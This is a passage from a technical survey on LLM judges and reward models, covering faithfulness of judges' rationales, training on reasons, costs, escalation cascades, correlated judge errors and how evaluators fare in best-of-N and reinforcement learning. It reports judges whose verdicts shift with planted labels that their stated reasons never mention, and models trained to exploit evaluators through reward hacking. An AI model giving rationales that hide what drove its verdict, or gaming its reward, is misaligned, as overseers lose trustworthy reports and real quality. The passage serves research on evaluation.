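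| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
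| Llama 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict depended on the date in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, yet none of its rationales mentioned the date. A similar earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that no rationale mentioned the planted labels.

Judges can also mention a label that has no apparent effect. On the ELI5 answers, Qwen's rationales mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity 46% of the time, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. For Gemma, the figures were 25% and 0 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the judges, and no rationale mentioned them.

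These results are limited to judges from 2024 and 2025 and to a prompt that asked for only a brief reason. The required output also put the choice before the reason, so the judges probably wrote their reasons after deciding. A judge that reasons first might reveal more. Using the labels can be reasonable, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right, but a developer who reads the judge's reasons would not know that it had relied on the labels.

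*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. A judge's short rationale might accurately describe some causes of its verdict and omit others. The paper also shows that automatic checks for whether reasoning mentions a hint are unreliable. On 100 examples labelled by hand, a checker based on GPT-OSS 20B was right 80% of the time but found only 31% of the cases in which the model had acknowledged the hint.

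### Editing the reasons

The other approach is to edit the reasons and see whether the verdict changes to match. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, sets two conditions for calling reasoning faithful. The reasoning must agree with the answer both before and after the edit, and the edit must change either the reasoning's position or the answer.

No one seems to have run this test on judges of chatbot answers. The closest work, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), is on fact-checking. It studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words in any order. The researchers inserted a wrong verdict that the model could not change, then had it write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right answer instead.

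They then gave the model the corrupted justifications and had it fill in only the verdict, which depended strongly on the justification. Normally, though, the model settles on a verdict within its first few steps and writes the justification afterwards. A model's verdict can therefore be sensitive to reasons that the model would usually add later. Ordinary judges write from left to right, so they may behave differently.

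*Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten changes to a model's reasoning had little effect on its decisions, often because the model ignored or quickly corrected text that did not fit. Replacements the model generated itself in the same context had much larger effects. A judge's verdict may therefore depend on its reasoning even if handwritten edits to that reasoning don't change the verdict.

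A judge's rationale can omit a bias even when the verdict depends on that rationale. For example, the label "1950" on a story might lead the judge to write that the story feels dated and to choose the other one for that reason. Editing the rationale would change the verdict, but the rationale would not show that the label had prompted the complaint.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a judge's verdict is correct. Several studies from 2026 also score the judge's reasons, mostly by comparing them with an annotator's.

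Wang, Liu and colleagues compared a judge's reasons with the human explanations in the HelpSteer3 preference data. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, and the judge listed its five main reasons. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason only once so that a vague remark could not match several points. The score is the share of the human points that the judge found. For the Tips ads, o3-mini found none of the four points and o3 found three.

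The best of 19 models scored only around 40%. o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although the two chose the preferred answer about equally often. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model pretending to share its developers' goals. The results show only that o3-mini's stated reasons differed from people's, not that it intended to deceive anyone. A low score can also be unfair, because a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the annotator missed.

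Wang, Wang and colleagues compared only the main points of the judge's and annotator's critiques. They counted a judge's critique as sound if its *F1 score* was above 0.5. This score combines the share of the judge's points that match the annotator's with the share of the annotator's points that the judge found. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques were common, at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small version of RM-R1. In mathematics, right answers rarely came from invalid reasoning, because guessing a solution is much harder than guessing which of two answers is better.

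In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The annotator had rejected the weaker answer for its historical errors.

Models are poor at checking critiques unless they have a human explanation to compare them with. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human explanation. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that developers should not rely on one model to check another's reasons without a human explanation.

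### Scoring reasons without a human explanation

Few preference datasets contain human explanations, so two other methods don't use them. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two answers and separate the important ones from unimportant ones such as decorative formatting. The judge turns the important differences into criteria, applies each one and then chooses an answer.

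A much larger model writes the reference reasons in advance. It drafts the criteria without seeing the full answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to favour one of them. The researchers keep an example only if the large model's verdict matches the preference label and its quotations appear in the answers.

During training, a smaller model compares the judge's points with the reference reasons. Suppose there are four reference reasons and the judge makes six points. Only the first four points count, which removes the incentive to list everything. If their match scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the reward is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, or zero if the verdict is wrong.

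Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, dispense with reference explanations altogether. Their method, DeCert, scores three properties of a rationale from 0 to 1:

- *Soundness*: whether the answers support its factual claims and its conclusions follow. A conclusion can be no more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on.
- *Coverage*: how many of the important issues it addresses. Another model lists these issues without seeing the rationale.
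- *Decision support*: whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

A rationale provides decision support if it justifies the choice even in the worst case for anything it leaves open. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). The rationale establishes that A leads on accuracy by at least 0.5 but does not cover style. In the worst case, the total is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.05. This is positive, so the rationale supports choosing A. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the worst case would be −0.1, and the rationale would not be enough to support that choice.

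The worst-case total of 0.05 becomes a decision-support score of (1 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.525. The overall score is the cube root of the three scores' product, so a rationale can't make up for false claims by covering many issues. However, language models do most of the checking and can make mistakes.

### What training on reasons changes

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the judge's reasons, so that lucky guesses would not be rewarded as much as careful comparisons. The score is higher when the reasons that match the annotator's come earlier. If the annotator gave two reasons and the judge's first and third match them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. If the judge's second and third match them, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

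Sun and colleagues used their scores to choose training examples. When all of a judge's attempts reached the right verdict, they trained it to prefer the attempt with the best rationale over the one with the worst, provided that the gap was large enough. Both studies also trained the same models on verdicts alone:

| Study and base model | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, with reasons |
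|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 30B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Training on reasons improved accuracy in every case. The two studies' JudgeBench scores are not comparable, because Sun and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders.

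Training changed the judge's reasons more than its accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone lowered the match with human reasons from 25% to 21%, while training on reasons raised it to 37%. The share of the judge's reasons that were praise for one answer, with no comparison to the other, rose from 18% to 62% after verdict-only training and fell to almost zero after training on reasons. On creative writing, which different annotators had labelled, the match with human reasons rose only from 24% to 25%.

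Rewarding reasons alone did not work. The judge learned to write good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them.

Human reasons seem especially useful when a judge has to decide which qualities matter. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with and without the annotator's explanation, then trained the version without the explanation to imitate the word probabilities of the version with it. In one story-writing task, the model was about to name originality as a criterion. The annotator's explanation had emphasised verifiable details, and with it the model gave more weight to words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

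The method beat verdict-only training by 2 to 9 points on the subjective categories tested and remained competitive on objective ones.

None of this shows that the explanations are faithful, because a judge trained to give the same reasons as people may still reach its verdict in another way. But Sun and colleagues found that their method made correct verdicts more stable when the answers swapped places, by up to 14.8 points over the untrained models, so at least one hidden influence, the order of the answers, became weaker.

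### Reward models that score named qualities

Some scalar reward models also offer a partial explanation. ArmoRM, for example, predicts separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness (weight 0.3), 0.3 for correctness (weight 0.6) and 0.6 for coherence (weight 0.1). The total is 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.48, and a developer can see that low correctness is the main reason it isn't higher.

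This breakdown is faithful in a limited but exact sense. The model calculates the total from those numbers, so raising correctness by 0.1 would add 0.06 to the total. A written rationale is not guaranteed to be connected to the verdict in this way.

However, the breakdown doesn't explain the individual scores. A low score for correctness doesn't show which sentence is false, and the model may have learned to associate correctness with length or a confident tone. The model can also score only the qualities that were rated in its training data.

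In Chen, Huang and colleagues' comparison, ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench's four main sections, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter RightDiff judge at 86.1%. On RM-Bench, RightDiff scored 76.1% to ArmoRM's 67.7%, mostly because it did better in mathematics and code. RightDiff had the best average in the comparison, which left out the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2. Skywork-Reward-V2 has higher reported scores on both benchmarks and produces no explanations.

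## What each kind of evaluator costs

A prompted judge takes very little work to set up, because the developer only has to write a prompt and check it on some examples. After that, the developer pays for every token the judge reads or writes. A scalar reward model needs preference labels and training before it can score anything, and more of both when the task changes. Each score then takes a single forward pass, which uses little compute. A developer can skip the labelling and training by downloading a reward model such as Skywork's, if the preferences it has learned suit the task.

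### The price of labels

Human labels are usually the largest set-up cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) calculates $1.30 to $1.55 per example from a 2022 project in which Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. That figure covers the workers' pay but not recruitment, training or software.

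Labels from a language model are much cheaper than human labels, and the gap has widened. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and a GPT-4 label cost $0.06. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent per example for general requests and two cents for summaries. That price covered the prompt, two answers and 32 verdicts from Qwen3-32B, and the majority verdict became the label.

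They also trained small chatbots on both kinds of data. At every budget they tested, up to $1,000, machine-labelled data did at least as well as human-labelled data. The experiment doesn't show that cheap labels produce an equally good reward model, because they trained the chatbots directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, and another language model judged the results. Lambert's rule of thumb is that machine labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased.

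Adapting a reward model to a new task requires more labels. Wang and colleagues adapted their general reward model to summaries with 3,000 labelled pairs, which would cost $3,900 at $1.30 each.

### Fees and delays

The Carnegie Mellon team behind *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured fees and delays on 120 judgments per judge, at the list prices of September 2026:

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median delay |
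|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 1.74 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 2.28 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | 3.14 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 0.87 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 seconds |
| JEV (decision-only) | $0.044 | 0.15 seconds |

GPT-6, the most expensive judge, costs 277 times as much as JEV. GPT-5.6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-6 and scored 1.1 points higher on accuracy over 4,850 judgments. The slowest 5% of GPT-6's verdicts took at least 3.86 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for JEV. These times include network delays.

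These fees are low for reasoning models because the judges wrote no rationale and most used a low reasoning setting. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens and its output is free, so its fee corresponds to about 1,050 input tokens per judgment. GPT-6 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If GPT-6 received a similar number of input tokens, they accounted for most of its fee.

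Longer reasoning or a written explanation would raise the fee. At GPT-6's price, writing 1,000 tokens per judgment would add $50 per 1,000 judgments, four times the whole fee in the table. Trained reasoning judges do write about that much. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of RM-R1 averages about 900 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

Checking each criterion in a separate request also costs more than checking the whole list at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-priced LLM judges both ways, and separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

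Decision-only judges are cheap because they generate no text, and developers can now run some themselves instead of paying for a service like JEV. The Carnegie Mellon team tested 21 open models, and six matched JEV's overall accuracy of 88.3% within sampling error. All but one of the larger models answered in 0.04 to 0.25 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor (GPU). Training for the task improved accuracy. Nine models tuned from Qwen 3.8 27B scored 85.2% to 89.0%, while the untuned model scored 83.5%.

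### Ranking 16 answers to 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts with 16 answers each and wants to find the best answer to each prompt. A scalar reward model needs one score per answer, or 1.6 million scores. A judge that compares every pair needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons per prompt, or 12 million. A knockout tournament needs only 15 per prompt, because each comparison eliminates one answer, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

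*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates the cost of running a model at $0.000134 per sample, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs that rents for $32.77 an hour. If a sample is one answer, the 1.6 million scores cost about $214 and take six and a half hours. With the fees measured at Carnegie Mellon, the judges would cost:

| Judge | Knockout (1.5 million comparisons) | Every pair (12 million comparisons) |
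|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $18,300 | $146,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $585 | $4,680 |
| JEV | $66 | $528 |

Judging each pair in both orders would double these amounts. Time can be a problem too, because services limit how many requests they accept. At 200 requests a minute, 12 million comparisons would take almost six weeks.

JEV's knockout costs less than scoring with the reward model. But the reward model's cost is a rough estimate from 2024, and a developer with newer or busier hardware might pay much less per score.

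### When training a reward model pays for itself

The $214 leaves out the cost of creating the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained one using a set of 7,118 human preference pairs. At $1.30 per label, labeling that many pairs would cost $9,253. If training took three hours on the eight-GPU machine, which is a guess, it would add $98, for a total of about $9,350, excluding salaries.

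Training pays for itself once the savings on each use add up to the set-up cost:

break-even volume = set-up cost / (judge's fee per use − reward model's cost per use)

For separate pairs, the reward model has to score two answers, which costs $0.00027. GPT-6's fee is $0.01218, so the break-even volume is 9,350 / 0.01191, or about 785,000 pairs. The same calculation for other judges and for prompts with 16 answers gives:

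| Alternative to the reward model | Separate pairs | Prompts with 16 answers, knockout | Prompts with 16 answers, every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 785,000 | 52,000 | 6,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77 million | 2.5 million | 209,000 |
| JEV | never | never | 3 million |

For the 100,000 prompts, training a reward model is cheaper than using GPT-6 but more expensive than using GPT-4.1 mini or JEV.

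The break-even point depends most on the price of labels. At $10 per label, the break-even point with GPT-6 on separate pairs rises to 6 million pairs. With machine-labelled examples at one cent each, it falls to about 14,000 pairs. A free reward model saves money from the first pair.

The calculation compares prices without accounting for quality. Xu and colleagues' reward model scored 68.0% on RM-Bench, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.1% without training as a judge. A more accurate reward model would probably need more or better labels, which would raise the break-even volume.

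### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also combine two evaluators, so that a cheap one settles the easy cases and an expensive one sees only the rest. This is called *escalation*, or a cascade. The Carnegie Mellon team used JEV and GPT-6:

1. JEV judges a pair in both orders, and a program averages each answer's two probabilities.
2. If the average for either answer reaches a threshold, say 90%, JEV's verdict stands.
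3. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its own verdict is final.

The developer sets the threshold by running both judges on about 100 labelled examples from the task. Each example gets a value *d*: −1 if GPT-6 alone is right and the combination is wrong, 1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The simple rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the average of *d* is at least −0.02, a loss of no more than two points. A stricter rule allows for the small sample:

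average of *d* − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* ≥ −0.02

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* the number of examples. In simulations with about 100 labels, the simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points on other data about 45% of the time. The stricter rule did so about 5% of the time.

The team first tested a threshold of 90%, fixed in advance with the simple rule, on 1,610 held-out pairs. It then used the stricter rule in a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of tasks where JEV was weak:

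| Test | Pairs escalated | Accuracy with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Fee, compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Both of these together | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| Live test, 570 pairs | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The combination beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points on the held-out pairs because some of JEV's confident verdicts were right where GPT-6 would have been wrong. Escalating 31% of pairs cost 41% of the fee, so the escalated pairs must have been more expensive than average. In the live test, escalation saved a quarter of the fee but almost no time. Most pairs had to wait for both judges, so the median delay was 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone.

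Escalation works badly if the labelled examples don't represent the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the simple rule set a threshold of 70% based on 96 examples, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. It then escalated too few JudgeBench pairs and lost 4.8 points on that benchmark.

A scalar reward model can also be the first stage, with the difference between its two scores measuring confidence. The team tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, accepting its choice when the scores differed by at least 4. On RewardBench, the combination beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points at 22% of the fee. On JudgeBench, it scored 6.7 points lower than GPT-6, because the Skywork model was often wrong even when its scores differed by at least 4.

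The first judge also has to be reasonably accurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* tested an open decision-only model in that role, and it did little better than guessing. Keeping 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy required sending 92% to 100% of the items on to the stronger judge, which saved almost nothing.

### Other ways to reason only when needed

Xu and colleagues send a comparison to DeepSeek-R1 when their reward model is uncertain about it. The reward model takes both answers at once and returns one number for the pair. They chose this design because a score for a single answer has no meaning on its own, which makes its uncertainty hard to define. To estimate uncertainty, they measure how far each pair is from the training data, because they expect a stronger judge to help most with unfamiliar pairs. A stronger judge may not help when people disagree about which answer is better.

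Two other systems use a single model for both stages. CAMEL, built on Qwen3 14B, first writes only its verdict, "A" or "B". If it gives that verdict odds below about 148 to 1, it writes a short reflection and decides again. During training, Zhu and colleagues gave it each pair twice, once starting from "A" and once from "B", so that it learned both to correct a wrong first verdict and to confirm a right one.

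*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two signs that the model is uncertain: similar probabilities for "A" and "B", and too much probability on other words. If both appear, a program adds "tie" to the prompt, a word the model has learned to treat as a signal to reason.

| System | Benchmark | Quick verdicts only | Reasoning when unsure | Always reasoning | Saving from selective reasoning |
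|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 57% of judge calls |
| Xu and colleagues | RM-Bench | 68.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 56% of judge calls |
| CAMEL | RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | – |
| CAMEL | RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | – |
| CAMEL | JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | – |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | RewardBench | 87.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 39% of tokens |
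| Fast-Slow, 8B | RM-Bench | 80.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 22% of tokens |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | JudgeBench | 65.1% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 6% of tokens |

The Fast-Slow model saved 22.5% of tokens on average, but very little on JudgeBench, where most pairs need reasoning. JEV's savings also shrank on hard tasks.

Sending the uncertain RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 77.1% when Xu and colleagues sent the same number of pairs at random. On RewardBench, their reward model took 107 seconds to judge all 2,985 pairs on four A100 GPUs. Selective escalation took 609 seconds, and sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113. Much of the difference comes from the hosted service's limit of 200 requests a minute, so these times are a poor measure of DeepSeek-R1's speed.

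### When judges make the same mistakes

Escalation can correct a mistake only if the first judge is unsure and the second judge is right. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this combination is rare on some tasks. They had two decision-only judges, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, and three low-priced LLM judges make the same 5,003 criterion judgments on material such as essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision-only judges, but they were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

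The LLM judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%) on its 12 most confident errors from each of seven rating tasks. If their errors had been independent of JEV's, they would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's wrong answer 95% of the time.

As a result, escalation mainly saved money. Escalating from JEV to a low-priced LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. But on most tasks it could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

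Some of these errors may be differences in grading standards. JEV and the LLM judges mostly gave lower ratings than people did, and the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several raters. Errors overlap less on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. A reasoning judge can probably correct a faulty calculation more easily than a grading standard that all the judges share.

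### Panels of judges

Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by having several judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with labels from 100 people per item. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

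effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, *φ* would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never count as more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. Five judges already provide about 2.0.

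The result was similar on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. With the same individual accuracy, nine independent judges would have reached 99.5% by majority vote.

Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. On the sentence task, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts differed from the human majority. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies barely reduced it, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy also helped little.

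A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $17.02 per 1,000 judgments at the Carnegie Mellon prices, more than GPT-6 alone. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges on RewardBench, the three would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. A panel can still make sense for a developer who has no labelled examples and so can't tell which judge is best. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels more accurate than the average judge, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one.

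## Choosing answers and training models with each evaluator

A scalar reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how good it will be at choosing among a model's answers, but is much less reliable for predicting training results, because training shifts the model's answers toward those the evaluator scores highly. Models can learn to exploit both scalar reward models and judges, including judges that reason.

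### Two uses with different demands

In *best-of-N*, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the evaluator ranks highest. The model stays the same. The evaluator only has to find the best of the N answers to each prompt, so mistakes lower in the ranking don't affect the choice.

Reinforcement learning changes the model, which after many updates may write answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator has to score those answers reliably too. If it overrates some kind of bad answer, training will make that kind more common. This is called *reward hacking*, where the model gets higher scores without giving better answers.

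*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model can write three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

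The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would score well on a benchmark of typical answers. But the rare third answer has the lowest quality and the highest reward, so reinforcement learning would push the model towards it.

Best-of-N runs the same risk when N is large. A single answer has an expected quality of 0.74. Keeping the highest-reward answer of four raises this to 0.84, because the model will probably write answer 1 at least once and answer 3 not at all. With 16 answers, the expected quality falls to 0.76. With 100, it falls to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is answer 3, which is always chosen when it appears.

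### Benchmark scores and results in use

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) tested reward models both for choosing answers and for training models. In the best-of-N experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2's Tulu project wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

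Because the reward models ranged from weak to strong, a correlation this high is less informative about how two models with similar scores compare. The factuality domain was the best predictor, while Focus and Ties were weaker. Scalar models tend to beat prompted judges on Focus, but that advantage may matter less for tasks like these seven. Malik and colleagues point out that the seven tests don't directly measure the skills that Focus and Ties require, which may still be valuable elsewhere.

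The training test used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% raised that average to around 60.3, the score of an existing Tulu model trained on the same preference data. Only reward models with low benchmark scores did noticeably worse. However, the paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, so these results would not show if a model improved and then got worse.

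The match between the reward model and the trained model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model, such as Llama's chat version instead of Tulu. Even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the trained model. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. A free reward model that works well for best-of-N may be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

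Benchmarks seem to be worse at predicting how well reward models choose answers and train other models when the best answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with their ranking when used for PPO training. For two other personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

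Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that mistakes affect training in different ways. Ranking two poor answers in the wrong order does little harm if training makes both rarer, but scoring one poor answer above all the good ones can ruin the model.

### A test with human votes

The tests above score the trained models automatically, whereas *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people judge them. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine leading reward models scored the answers, and the researchers paired the answer each one scored highest with a lower-ranked one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190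 votes on the resulting models in six days.

| Reward model that chose the training pairs | Arena score of the trained Llama |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

The margin of error is about 10 points either way. The 44 points between first and last place mean that people would prefer the first model about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest, Nemotron-4 340B. (Some of the researchers had also helped to develop Athene.)

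A reward model's pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Both this test and the nine-model experiment used votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, which probably raised the correlation. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weak area. With only nine reward models, these correlations are rough, and the true value behind the 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95.

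Frick and colleagues combined the vote data with tests of correctness in the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. The prompted judges GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 67.7% and 67.3% of the votes, slightly more than the best scalar model, Athene 70B, at 66.6%. The researchers did not train any models with these judges, so it is unclear whether doing so would have produced better chatbots.

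### Choosing finished answers and guiding unfinished ones

The JETTS benchmark from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* tests critiques and compares judges with reward models on two other ways of improving answers without training. Its judges are 2024 models trained to judge.

In *reranking*, the evaluator chooses among ten complete answers. One is the model's default answer, written at temperature 0, and the other nine involve some randomness. JETTS measures how much of the possible improvement the evaluator achieves:

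helpfulness = (evaluator's result − default result) / (best possible result − default result)

Suppose the default answers solve 60% of the problems and a perfect evaluator's choices would solve 80%. An evaluator whose choices solve 64% has a helpfulness of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. A negative value means the developer would have done better to keep the default answers.

In *step-by-step search*, the evaluator guides the answer as the model writes it. The model writes ten possible first lines and the evaluator keeps five. The model then continues each in two ways, the evaluator keeps five of those ten, and the process repeats. Some reward models, called *process reward models*, suit this task because they learn to score the individual steps of a solution.

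| Evaluator | Reranking | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B (judge) | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B (judge) | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Qwen process reward model 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The two 70-billion-parameter judges in the table beat the best of three scalar reward models at reranking, but the scalar models have only 8 to 27 billion parameters. The judges also made 45 comparisons for each set of ten answers, whereas a scalar model needs only ten scores. No judge with 8 billion parameters came close to the best scalar model. The two Skywork judges differ by only 4 points on the first RewardBench, so this benchmark captures little of the difference in their usefulness.

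Almost all the evaluators helped with following instructions, and most helped with mathematics, but on code their choices were mostly worse than the default program. In mathematics, a developer can also take the most common final answer among the ten without using an evaluator. No judge reliably beat this method. The judges that clearly beat it on some problems had 70 billion parameters and were mostly helping weaker models.

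Asking the judges to rate each answer from 1 to 5 took fewer calls but usually worked worse than asking them to compare pairs. The judges rated answers too highly and often gave several the top rating. The results could range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how the developer broke these ties.

In step-by-step search, the small process reward model beat every judge, including some that were ten times its size. The judges had been trained to assess complete answers rather than unfinished ones. JETTS included no strong reasoning models, which might do better at both tasks.

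### Why a good correlation can hide poor choices

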